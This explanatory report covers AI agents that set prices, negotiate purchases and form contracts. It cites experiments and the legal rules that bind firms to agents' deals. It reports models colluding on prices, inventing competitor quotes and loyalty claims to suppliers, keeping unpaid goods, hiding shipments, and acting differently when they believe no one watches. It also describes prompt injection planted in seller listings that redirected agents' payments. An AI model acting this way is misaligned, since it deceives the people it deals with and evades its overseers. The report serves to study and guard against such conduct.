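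Small changes in the instructions made a large difference to prices. Both versions instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first also included an instruction to do nothing that would undermine profitability, while the second included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Agents given the first version set higher prices and showed more concern about price wars in their notes. A shop owner could easily write the first version without thinking about competitors.

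Two firms that got high prices in this way would probably not break Section 1, because they made no agreement, but their customers would pay about as much as they would to a cartel. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests a similar effect. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and found that where a station had only one or two local competitors, margins rose only if all of them had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how the stations set prices, so they can't show exactly how the software caused the increase.

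### Objections to the Arena evidence

The models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The models may have treated the Arena as a game, and people who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie at work. Lukas Petersson replies, according to Inc. Russia, that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. His point is a good reason to take the results seriously, but it doesn't show how often a firm's own agent would collude. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed points out that Anthropic's tests and the Arena measured different conditions, so both results may be right.

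The instructions also pushed the models towards profit. In the single-agent version, they are told that only their bank balance counts. But the models were not told to form a cartel, and AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a talk by Petersson stresses that the agents colluded without any prompt to do so. Luna's instructions at Andon Market were also to make a profit, which is what most owners would ask for. A useful experiment would be to repeat the July round with one added sentence forbidding the agents to discuss prices with competitors.

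The lack of enforcement is probably the most important difference from a real market. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, seemingly to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that refuses in order to avoid consequences might behave better in a market with regulators. But it might also collude whenever it concluded that nobody was reading its email, which would be true at many small firms.

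None of these conditions makes collusion inevitable. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also competed for the highest balance, but they did not collude on prices. A firm should therefore test the specific model it plans to use, and test again after an upgrade, since Opus 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8.

### What a firm can check

The simplest control is a minimum and a maximum price that the agent can't change. The minimum prevents sales below cost. The maximum limits how much customers can lose through a cartel, as long as the firm calculates the maximum from its own costs. With a limit of cost plus 30%, a bottle that costs the firm $1.50 could sell for at most $1.95, so the software would have blocked the $2.15 price. A firm may choose its own minimum margin, but it must not set one because a competitor has promised to do the same.

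Blocking contact with competitors is more effective against the behaviour seen in the Arena. The firm can let its agent email only approved suppliers and customers, and forward any messages from competitors to a person. Some competitors are also suppliers, as Opus 5 was when it went into wholesaling, and a person should handle those relationships too. If a competitor proposes a price, that person should reject it in writing and call a lawyer, because in Europe silence can count against the firm.

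Human approval of prices is a weak check here. A reviewer who sees a drink go from $2.05 to $2.15 has no reason to object unless they also see the email that led to the change, so the approval screen should show any outside message the agent relied on. TechRepublic recommends human review of price changes above a set level of risk or value, but a ten-cent rise would fall below most thresholds.

The firm should also keep the agent's emails, instructions and reasoning, and have a monitor or a person search them for talk of price floors, truces and dividing up products. In July, Opus's offer of a truce looked friendly, and only its reasoning showed that Opus meant to break the truce. These records could hurt the firm in court, but they could also help it get leniency, which the Justice Department offers to the first cartel member that comes forward, provided that it reports promptly after discovering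 the offence.

Contact rules and saved messages don't help against agents that keep prices high without communicating. To check for this, a firm could adapt the test that Calvano and colleagues used, giving the agent a simulated competitor, lowering that competitor's price for a day, and watching how the agent responds. Matching the cut to keep its customers is ordinary competition. But if the agent cuts its price far below the competitor's and then returns to the old high price, someone should read its notes before it sets any real prices.

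## Agents that negotiate purchases: Walmart's suppliers and Project Deal

Large companies began to automate negotiations with suppliers before language models could run a shop. Walmart buys too little from thousands of its suppliers to justify hours of a buyer's time, so it used to offer them standard terms without bargaining. By 2021 it was using a chatbot from the software company Pactum to negotiate with a person at the supplier, according to Fortune (2021).

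### How Pactum's software bargains

People make the main decisions before the chatbot sends its first message. The trade magazine Chain Store Age reports that Pactum's analysts start by mapping a "value function", which describes how much each term is worth. Managers at the buying company then choose the suppliers and define the trades they would accept. Examples in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* include paying a supplier earlier for a lower price, or promising 60 days' notice instead of keeping the right to end the contract at any time.

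Earlier payment is worth something because it saves interest. Suppose a supplier is due $10,000 in 60 days and Walmart offers to pay in 30. If the supplier borrows at 12% a year and Walmart at 5% (both rates are invented), the change is worth:

- to the supplier: $10,000 × 12% × 30/365 = $99
- to Walmart: $10,000 × 5% × 30/365 = $41, as a cost

Any discount between $41 and $99 leaves both sides better off. At $70, each gains $29.

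If Walmart instead pays 30 days later and gives nothing in return, it gains $41 and the supplier loses $99. Yet longer payment times are a large part of what Pactum sells. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* advertises that ten more days on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million in cash. The buyer keeps that cash only while the longer terms last, and at 5% interest it is worth about $1.4 million a year. In one of Pactum's illustrations, a supplier accepts payment after 75 days instead of 30 in return for an invitation to every future tender, which may not bring it any work.

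The supplier can accept one of the chatbot's proposals or make a counteroffer. In another illustration, the agent asks for a 2% year-end discount, the supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent agrees because 1.5% is within the buyer's range. The agent refers anything outside the range to the buyer's staff. Once both sides sign, the software can copy the new terms into the buyer's records. Pactum reports that suppliers sign a quarter of the agreements within a day of the first email. In practice, the buyer's staff approve deals within the range when they set it, before they know which suppliers will get which terms.

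### The Canadian pilot and later use

Walmart first tested the chatbot in Canada on things it uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to ASCM, an association for supply chain managers. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) reports that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 small suppliers Walmart invited, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. The conference organiser ProcureCon counts 89 suppliers, which would mean about 57 agreements instead of 64. It also words the payment result differently, so 35 days may have been the length of the extension rather than the new average.

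Later estimates of the savings are higher. Pactum claimed average savings of 3% for Walmart in early 2023, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, and MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10%. These figures don't show that the chatbot got better at bargaining, because Walmart had extended it to other countries and larger suppliers. Suppliers that nobody had negotiated with for years might also have given a discount to any person who asked. Pactum also found that 82% of Walmart's suppliers preferred its software to a human, but many of them had never had a human to negotiate with.

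Pactum's agents have won just over $21 million in discounts from more than 50,000 negotiations, or roughly $420 per negotiation, not counting the value of longer payment times. Two days of a human buyer's time would cost more than that.

Walmart now uses the software at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026). The degree of human approval varies by firm and purchase. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI negotiate restocking terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. Walmart (2025) was more cautious about agents in general and was still deciding which actions needed human approval.

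In a passage on European rules, Revilla and Saenz also warn that AI must not send contracts to suppliers without human approval. This is sensible advice for many contracts, but it overstates what the law requires. The EU's data protection law restricts automated decisions about individuals, and its AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Neither would normally apply to buying packaging from another company.

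Newer products bring in a person for other reasons. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes Duvo.ai, whose software estimates what a product should cost from materials, labour, transport and a reasonable margin for the supplier. It then accepts or rejects the supplier's price, and calls a person if the supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers. These triggers protect the relationship with the supplier better than they protect the budget. If the estimate is too high, the software will accept an inflated price, and no person will be called because the supplier has no reason to object.

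Walmart is also preparing to sell to customers' AI agents. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that shoppers will be able to authorise an agent and either limit its spending or approve each purchase. Once retailers and suppliers both use agents, a negotiation may have no person on either side.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested such a market in December 2025. Sixty-nine employee volunteers in its San Francisco office each got a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without ever asking the employees to approve a deal.

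Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know about this difference. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and after it the employees met and exchanged their goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

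People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. In another case, the opening price explains part of the gap. Opus started at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers raised the price to $65, while Haiku started at $40 and came down to $35. Anthropic notes that its price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

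Participants later saw the results of all four runs and rated how fair each deal was from 1 to 7, where 4 was even. Deals negotiated by Opus averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Participants ranked whole bundles of goods, and getting something they really wanted may have mattered more to them than a few dollars.

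A manager who approves an agent's purchases one at a time could miss the same difference. A price of $22 looks as reasonable as $20 unless the manager has a second quote or a record of past prices. The effect would probably be smaller for mugs than for used bikes, because wholesalers publish mug prices.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than other buyers.

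Some mistakes had little to do with how capable the model was. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had, which it could have avoided by asking them. Another, looking for a bike, said in its ad that it could spend up to $100. Anthropic does not recommend running agents without any approval in the real world, and the participants in this market were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

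### Fast replies and planted instructions

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a less friendly market. In their simulation, mostly the work of Microsoft researchers, customers' agents order meals or hire contractors, and other agents represent the businesses. The customer's gain is:

gain = (value of the order, if it meets every requirement) − price

The simulation sets the value at twice the average price. If a meal normally costs $20, a customer who pays $20 gains $20 if the meal is the right one, and loses $20 if they wanted outdoor seating and don't get it.

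The agents seldom compared offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. When offers differ in quality, this means a business can win more orders by replying faster than by charging less. The agents also did worse with more choice. When they had 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

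A firm can avoid much of this by having ordinary software collect quotes until a deadline and then show them all to the agent at once. Electronic auctions already work in a similar way. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart has held auctions with up to 150 suppliers in about two hours, after checking that each supplier could do the work.

The researchers also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive used prompt injection, which is text written to look like an instruction to the model. One example was a claim that competitors were under FBI investigation and that agents must not contact them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it was among the worst at waiting for a second offer. GPT-4o and two small models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B,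 often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instruction.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones probably resist such tricks better. But a firm may well use a small, cheap model for small purchases, and a supplier can put the same kind of text in a catalogue or an email.

### Agents that lie to suppliers

Buying agents also deceive suppliers. Inc. quotes emails from the Vending-Bench 2 simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 asked a supplier for a better price and said it would buy more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. When the supplier lowered its prices, Opus replied that other distributors were quoting $0.50 to $0.80 for crisps. Andon Labs found that Opus had made these quotes up. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Opus also told a supplier it was a loyal and exclusive customer, although it had bought from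 competitors, and won a 40% price cut.

Later models have not steadily improved. Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using such tactics, but Andon Labs caught Claude Fable 5 inventing a competing distributor with a lower price, and Opus 5 also made up rival quotes. The three models that refused to form cartels in September 2026 all deceived suppliers. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A firm can't assume that a model that refuses to fix prices will be honest with suppliers.

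Fable 5 lied in negotiations but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to get it to. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the behavior rather than how much harm it does. If so, the model would be more willing to invent a quote because the supplier can't see what its competitors have offered. A few simulated runs aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

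### When a false statement undoes the contract

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that persuades the other side to make a contract. In England and the United States, the misled party can usually rescind the contract, which cancels the deal and requires each side to return what it received. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, requires that the statement was either fraudulent or material (likely to influence a reasonable person), and that the other side was justified in relying on it. A material statement can be enough even if the speaker believed it, so a supplier may not have to prove that a language model intended to deceive anyone.

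Bluffing is legal up to a point, and the statements that Opus 4.6 made to suppliers fall on both sides of the line.

| What the agent tells the supplier | How a court would probably see it |
| --- | --- |
| Your prices are far too high | Opinion, so not a misrepresentation |
| I will buy only from you | A statement of intention, false if the buyer had no such plan at the time |
| I already buy only from you | A false statement of fact if the buyer also uses other suppliers |
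| Another distributor has quoted $0.50 | A false statement of fact if there is no such quote |

The supplier can look up how much the customer has bought from it, so it would struggle to claim that a false figure for those orders misled it. It can't check the customer's purchases from competitors this way. The best evidence that the agent misstated its intentions may be its own notes, if they show that it was planning to order elsewhere when it wrote the email.

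Courts have disagreed about invented offers, and some have treated them as ordinary sales talk. But in *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim by a tenant who had agreed to a higher rent because the landlord lied about having an offer from someone else. A buyer who invents a cheaper supplier is doing much the same thing.

A supplier that wants to rescind must act reasonably soon after it discovers the lie, and it can't get back crisps that customers have eaten. It may be able to claim damages instead. If a false claim of loyalty reduced a $1,000 order to $600, the supplier could seek up to $400, provided it can show it would otherwise have got the full price. The goods GPT-6 Sol didn't pay for are a simpler case, because the buyer owes the money. A shop that kept quiet about a duplicate shipment would normally have to return the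 goods or pay for them.

Human approval of the final order wouldn't necessarily protect the firm if its agent lied to the supplier. If a court treats the agent's emails as the firm's own statements, it matters little that the owner signed in good faith without reading them, because the lie still persuaded the supplier to agree.

### Fixed terms or free conversation

Pactum's chatbot, as MIT Sloan Management Review described it in 2023, gives predictable results because it can agree only to terms that people have already approved. The agents in Project Deal and Vending-Bench 2, by contrast, could write anything.

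| | Negotiator with pre-approved terms | Free-form agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it can gain | Small improvements from thousands of suppliers | New suppliers, unusual trades and lower prices through long bargaining |
| What it can concede by mistake | The worst terms in its range, to every supplier | Any price, promise or secret that fits in an email |
| What a person must check | The range and the contract wording before launch, then a sample of the results | Each large deal and the messages that led to it |

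A mistake in the range can be expensive because the software repeats it. Suppose a firm wants a discount of at least 1% for paying early, but somebody enters 0.1%. If 2,000 suppliers each send an invoice for $10,000, the firm could lose up to 0.9% of $20 million, or $180,000. Nobody would review the deals, because each one would be within the limits. Suppliers may also learn where the limits are. A supplier that is asked for 2% and gets 1.5% accepted has a good reason to offer 1% next year.

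A free-form agent makes more varied mistakes. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had received an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. It also overpaid for soda, at $2.40 a can. A maximum price in the payment software would stop the soda purchase, but it wouldn't stop the agent from promising to buy from only one supplier. Such a promise costs nothing at the time but may prevent the firm from accepting a better offer later. A reviewer has to check the emails for these promises, since they may not appear on the order.

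A firm could let the agent write the messages while ordinary software controls the prices, terms and payments, much as it can for reorders. The software could also hold back any email that mentions a rival supplier's quote unless the agent attaches the quote from the firm's records, and check claims of loyalty against past orders. TechRepublic's advice on human review also covers claims made in supplier negotiations. The threshold for review should be low for statements about other suppliers, because a person can check in a minute or two whether a quote exists.

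## When a contract that no human read is binding

A firm is usually bound by terms that its AI agent settled by email, even if nobody at the firm has read them. Whether a contract exists depends mainly on what the two sides communicated to each other, and much less on who composed the messages.

### What a valid contract needs

| Requirement | Meaning | Does an agent's involvement put it in doubt? |
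| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | One side accepts the other's offer | Yes, if no person knew of the offer or the acceptance |
| Certain terms | A court can work out what each side must do | Only if the messages omit or contradict something important |
| Intention | Both sides appear to want a legally binding deal | Somewhat, because software has no intentions that the law recognises |
| Consideration | Each side gives something in return | No, since goods for money are enough |
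| Authority | Whoever agrees for a company has the power to do so | Yes, especially when the agent exceeds a limit |
| Lawful purpose | The deal isn't illegal | No, although an agent may miss the problem, as with the onion contract |
| Required form | Some contracts need writing, a signature or a deed | Yes, if the law requires a signature |

English and American law require consideration, but many other legal systems don't. English courts presume that businesses intend their deals to be binding, and American courts rarely treat that intention as a separate requirement.

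Signature requirements can make a contract that no human read hard to enforce. In most American states, a supplier can't enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a record signed by the buyer, unless an exception applies. An electronic signature is enough, but the National Consumer Law Center's *Challenging Electronic Assent* notes that the signer must intend to sign, and that whoever wants to enforce a contract must prove that the parties made one. When an agent types the firm's name under an order, no person intends to sign at that moment.

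One of the exceptions often solves this problem for a supplier that deals with another business. If the supplier promptly sends a written confirmation and the buyer doesn't object in writing within ten days of receiving it, the buyer can no longer use the missing signature as a defence. If the buyer's agent files confirmations without showing them to anyone, the firm could unknowingly lose this defence.

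When two agents bargain over many messages, the terms they agree on may be unclear. In 2026, the American Arbitration Association released an open-source method for attaching legal terms to deals that agents make. According to Law360's *AAA Rolls Out Protocol For AI Agent Transactions*, the association believes that most deals between agents lack verifiable terms. A deal with a missing term can still be binding, because American sales law lets a court fill in a reasonable price or delivery date, but the court would struggle to guess the quantity.

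### A contract that an agent drafted and a person signed

If the owner of the gift shop signs a contract that an AI agent wrote, the contract is as valid as one written by a lawyer or made from a downloaded template. The signature counts as agreement, so it normally binds the shop even if the owner didn't read the document.

The agent's drafting can still affect what the contract means. Suppose the owner and the supplier agreed on 200 mugs, but the agent's draft says 200 mugs a month for two years, and both sides sign it without noticing. A court can correct a document that fails to record what both sides had agreed (called reformation in American law and rectification in English law). The owner would need good evidence of the earlier agreement, such as emails. If the supplier had noticed the monthly quantity and thought the owner wanted it, the owner would have a much weaker case.

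Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous clause against the side that supplied the wording, which would be the shop, since its agent wrote the draft. But a signed contract can protect the shop from promises its agent made earlier. Many contracts include a clause stating that the document contains the whole agreement, which usually prevents the supplier from enforcing an additional promise from the agent's emails. The clause protects the shop less reliably if the emails contained lies.

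### The American statutes

When an AI agent accepts a contract itself, there is no human signature to settle whether the contract is binding. The main American statute on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted in 1999 for the states to adopt. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The exception is New York, which has its own statute on electronic signatures.

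UETA defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of starting an action or responding to one "without review or action by an individual", which is broad enough to cover both a 1999 ordering system and a language model. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the central rule, allows the parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

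Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. It defeats the argument that a contract is void because no human read it, but the firm can still argue that the terms were too vague, that the supplier lied, or that the message didn't come from the firm. The drafters' official comments explain that when machines make a contract, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used them.

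Section 9 covers attribution, the rule that treats a system's action as that of a particular person or company. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any manner. Under the comments, an electronic agent's acts count as those of the person who uses it, because the software is considered a tool. A supplier could therefore use server logs, the firm's email address and payments for earlier orders to show that an order was the firm's act. If a thief broke into the mailbox and placed the order, it would normally not be attributable to the firm, because neither the firm nor its agent had acted.

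Section 10, on errors, protects a human being who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the section more broadly, as letting individuals avoid an agent's transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, so the rule helps firms less than that description may suggest.

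A shopkeeper who types 2,000 instead of 200 on a wholesaler's website could use this rule if the site had no confirmation page. A firm whose agent makes the same error would have to rely on the general law of mistake instead. The rule can also work against the firm. If a supplier's employee mistypes a price in a message to the firm's agent, and the agent accepts immediately, the employee may be able to withdraw the price. An agent that repeats the terms and asks for confirmation before accepting would reduce this risk.

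The federal statute, commonly called E-SIGN, dates from 2000 and appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, points out that the statute doesn't define what makes an action attributable. Courts usually decide that under the state's version of UETA or the common law, the rules that judges have developed in earlier cases.

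### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In the common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. The agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and can be sued for breaching it. Software can't consent to the role, owe duties or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) therefore classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". UETA's term "electronic agent" is misleading, since the act's drafters also thought of the software as a tool.

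A firm isn't bound by every contract that a human employee makes in its name. It is bound if it gave the employee actual authority, or if the employee had apparent authority, which arises when the firm leads the other side to believe that the employee has authority. Apparent authority matters when an agent breaks its instructions. If a shop introduces someone as its buyer and pays for that person's orders for a year, a supplier can reasonably assume that the next order is also valid, even if the shop privately told the buyer to spend no more than $10,000.

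A court could apply similar reasoning to software without treating it as a person. It would consider what a reasonable supplier would have concluded from the firm giving the agent a mailbox in the company's name, letting it negotiate and paying the invoices. The court could reach the same result by treating the agent's email as the firm's own message and reading it as a reasonable supplier would.

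The two approaches differ when the agent misstates its own authority. A human employee can't normally create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the supplier's belief must come from something the principal did. Suppose an AI agent falsely tells a supplier by email that the owner has approved a larger order. By analogy with an employee, the claim alone shouldn't bind the firm. But if the agent is only a tool, the email is the firm's own statement that it has approved the order. Firms may therefore prefer courts to treat their agents like employees here, even though the comparison is legally inaccurate. The problem is realistic, since Luna wrote that a dismissal had already been "greenlit".

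Suppliers, however, have a good argument for holding the firm to the contract. When a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal isn't bound, the supplier can usually sue the agent personally. An AI agent has no money, so a supplier that loses against the firm may have nobody else to sue. The firm also chose the agent and could have put a limit in the payment software, which the supplier could not do.

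Older cases mostly favour treating software as a tool. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated after the driver had an accident. But that computer followed fixed rules. UETA's drafters foresaw that software might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but they didn't say what should change.

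### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a common text for legislators and has no force until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models often do.

Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action something is, that procedure applies. A firm and its supplier could agree, for example, that any order above $10,000 counts as the firm's only if it includes a code that an employee has to release. Without an agreed procedure, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising result is not enough to avoid attribution.

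It is sometimes hard to tell who "uses" a system. The guide lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, and what the parties usually do. For an ordinary firm that rents a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, these factors point to the firm, which chose the task and gets the goods. A company like Polsia, which sells agent-run businesses to customers, would be a harder case if it controlled most of the settings while a customer received the profits.

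Article 7 doesn't replace the law of agency. If an employee uses an AI agent to place an order, the action may be attributed to the employee under Article 7, and agency law then determines whether the employee has bound the company. Attribution only identifies the person behind the message, and that person's liability depends on other law.

Article 8 is optional, because some of those involved in drafting the law thought that it might interfere with existing national rules. It starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system does, and then makes an exception. The other side can't rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

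- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or ought to have known, that the firm didn't expect it

The guide's test for the first condition is objective, so an owner who was honestly surprised may still fail it. This could seriously weaken owners' cases as evidence about agents accumulates. Project Vend and later experiments showed agents ignoring their instructions, and a supplier could argue that any firm should now expect this. The firm could reply that it expected occasional errors but not this particular order. The guide gives this reply some support by describing an unexpected action as one the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known about it from the start.

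No country is on record as having enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of which countries have adopted its texts, dated 1 September, has no column for this one. Mauritius has come close. The Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the automated systems did. The Act has no equivalent of Article 7 or 8, and the government has yet to proclaim the date it takes effect. Its rule on typing errors is clearer than UETA's because it expressly covers an employee who makes the error on behalf of a company.

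More countries may follow, since the Commonwealth adopted its own model law on digital trade in September 2025. The law is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

Lawyers disagree about how much new law AI agents require. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, considers UNCITRAL's earlier texts inadequate for autonomous AI and sees the Model Law as a way to fill the gap. The official guide rests on the more conservative assumption that existing contract law can handle most problems. In an American state with UETA, Articles 5 and 7 would change little, but Article 8 would add more because UETA has no rule for when a firm's own agent does something unexpected.

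### Model terms for business contracts

Two businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent organisation that works to improve European law, is preparing terms for this with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved. Firms could add the terms to a long-term supply agreement, or an online marketplace could include them in its rules.

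The parties promise not to challenge a contract solely because no human supervised the system that made it. Each side bears the legal effects of what its own system does. They then choose one of four rules for an "unexpected outcome".

| Option | What happens after an unexpected order |
| --- | --- |
| A | The order doesn't bind the firm whose system placed it |
| B | The firm promptly objects, and the two sides can agree to cancel the order |
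| C | The firm promptly gives notice that it rejects the order, or that it accepts it |
| D | The firm must promptly reject the order, or it remains bound |

Option B protects the buyer poorly, since the supplier can apparently refuse to cancel. Option C may be too generous, because the buyer can keep an accidental order that turns out to be a bargain and reject one that doesn't. Suppose an agent orders too many mugs on Monday and their market price rises on Tuesday. The buyer could accept the order and sell the extra mugs at a profit, while the supplier has no right to withdraw. A short deadline, such as one working day, would limit this. Option D seems the most practical for ordinary purchases, because a supplier that hears nothing can start packing.

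Much depends on how the contract defines "unexpected". The draft lets the parties compare the action with limits in the contract, with what it was reasonable to expect, or with the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. The last definition is risky for a supplier that can't see the settings, because the buyer might cite a limit the supplier didn't know about.

A buyer released from an order can still owe money. Under another term in the draft, each side guarantees that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. If the contract sets a limit of $10,000 and the buyer forgets to enter it, Option A would release the buyer from a $60,000 order, but the supplier could claim damages for the broken guarantee. If a contract allows only systems on an agreed list, and the list names a particular model, a routine upgrade could make every later order a breach.

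### English law

England has no equivalent of section 14 of UETA, but its courts have long accepted contracts that machines make. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver made a contract with a car park by taking a ticket from an automatic machine. In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), the High Court accepted that software could conclude insurance contracts without human involvement. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that existing law could also accommodate contracts made by computer code.

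English courts judge agreement objectively. If the agent's message would lead a reasonable supplier to think the firm had accepted, the firm probably has, whatever its owner privately wanted. An ordinary sale of goods doesn't need a signature in England, so a supplier can avoid the American problem of proving an intention to sign. Contracts for land and guarantees of another person's debt do need a signature, which is another reason to keep an agent away from leases and loans.

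English law also protects principals from careless suppliers. In *East Asia v PT Satria* (2019), the Privy Council held that someone can't rely on apparent authority if they failed to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. The Privy Council hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, and English judges treat its decisions as highly persuasive. If a shop usually orders $1,000 of goods and its agent tries to order $60,000, the supplier may have to call the owner to check.

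### Court decisions and new proposals

The best-known recent ruling on AI agents concerns computer access, not contracts. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction Amazon had won against Comet, the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent. Based only on the evidence it had, the court treated the user, who gives the agent its instructions, as the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-crime statute. This fits the view of agents as tools, but it doesn't establish that the user is bound by everything the agent buys.

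In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the passenger won because the airline had negligently given false information, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot could make a contract.

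Neither ruling covers a firm whose language-model agent exceeds its purchasing limit, and the Future of Privacy Forum's review and the ELI draft don't cite one that does. A lower court may have issued one, but for now a firm's lawyer would have to argue from the statutes and from cases about simpler machines.

The European Commission proposed new rules for consumers' agents on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500, a consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria such as a price above a set maximum, or none. If the agent's provider receives a commission or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. These rules wouldn't cover a firm's purchases from its suppliers, though a firm could sensibly adopt the same rule on commissions.

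Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a more radical change. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a proposed "Artificial Intelligence Company" in which an AI agent would manage daily business under close regulatory supervision. A supplier would then have a company to sue, but would still need to know how much money the company had.

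### A $60,000 order from an agent with a $10,000 limit

Suppose the gift shop tells its agent to spend no more than $10,000 on any order. The agent emails a supplier and orders 12,000 mugs at $5 each, a total of $60,000. The supplier accepts, and nobody at the shop reads the emails until the next day. The table gives the most likely results, assuming that under a contract using the ELI terms, whether an order is unexpected depends on the limits written in that contract.

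| Situation | American and English law | Model Law, with Article 8 | ELI terms, Option D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The limit was secret | The shop is bound, unless the order should have made the supplier suspicious | The same | The shop is bound, because the contract doesn't mention the limit |
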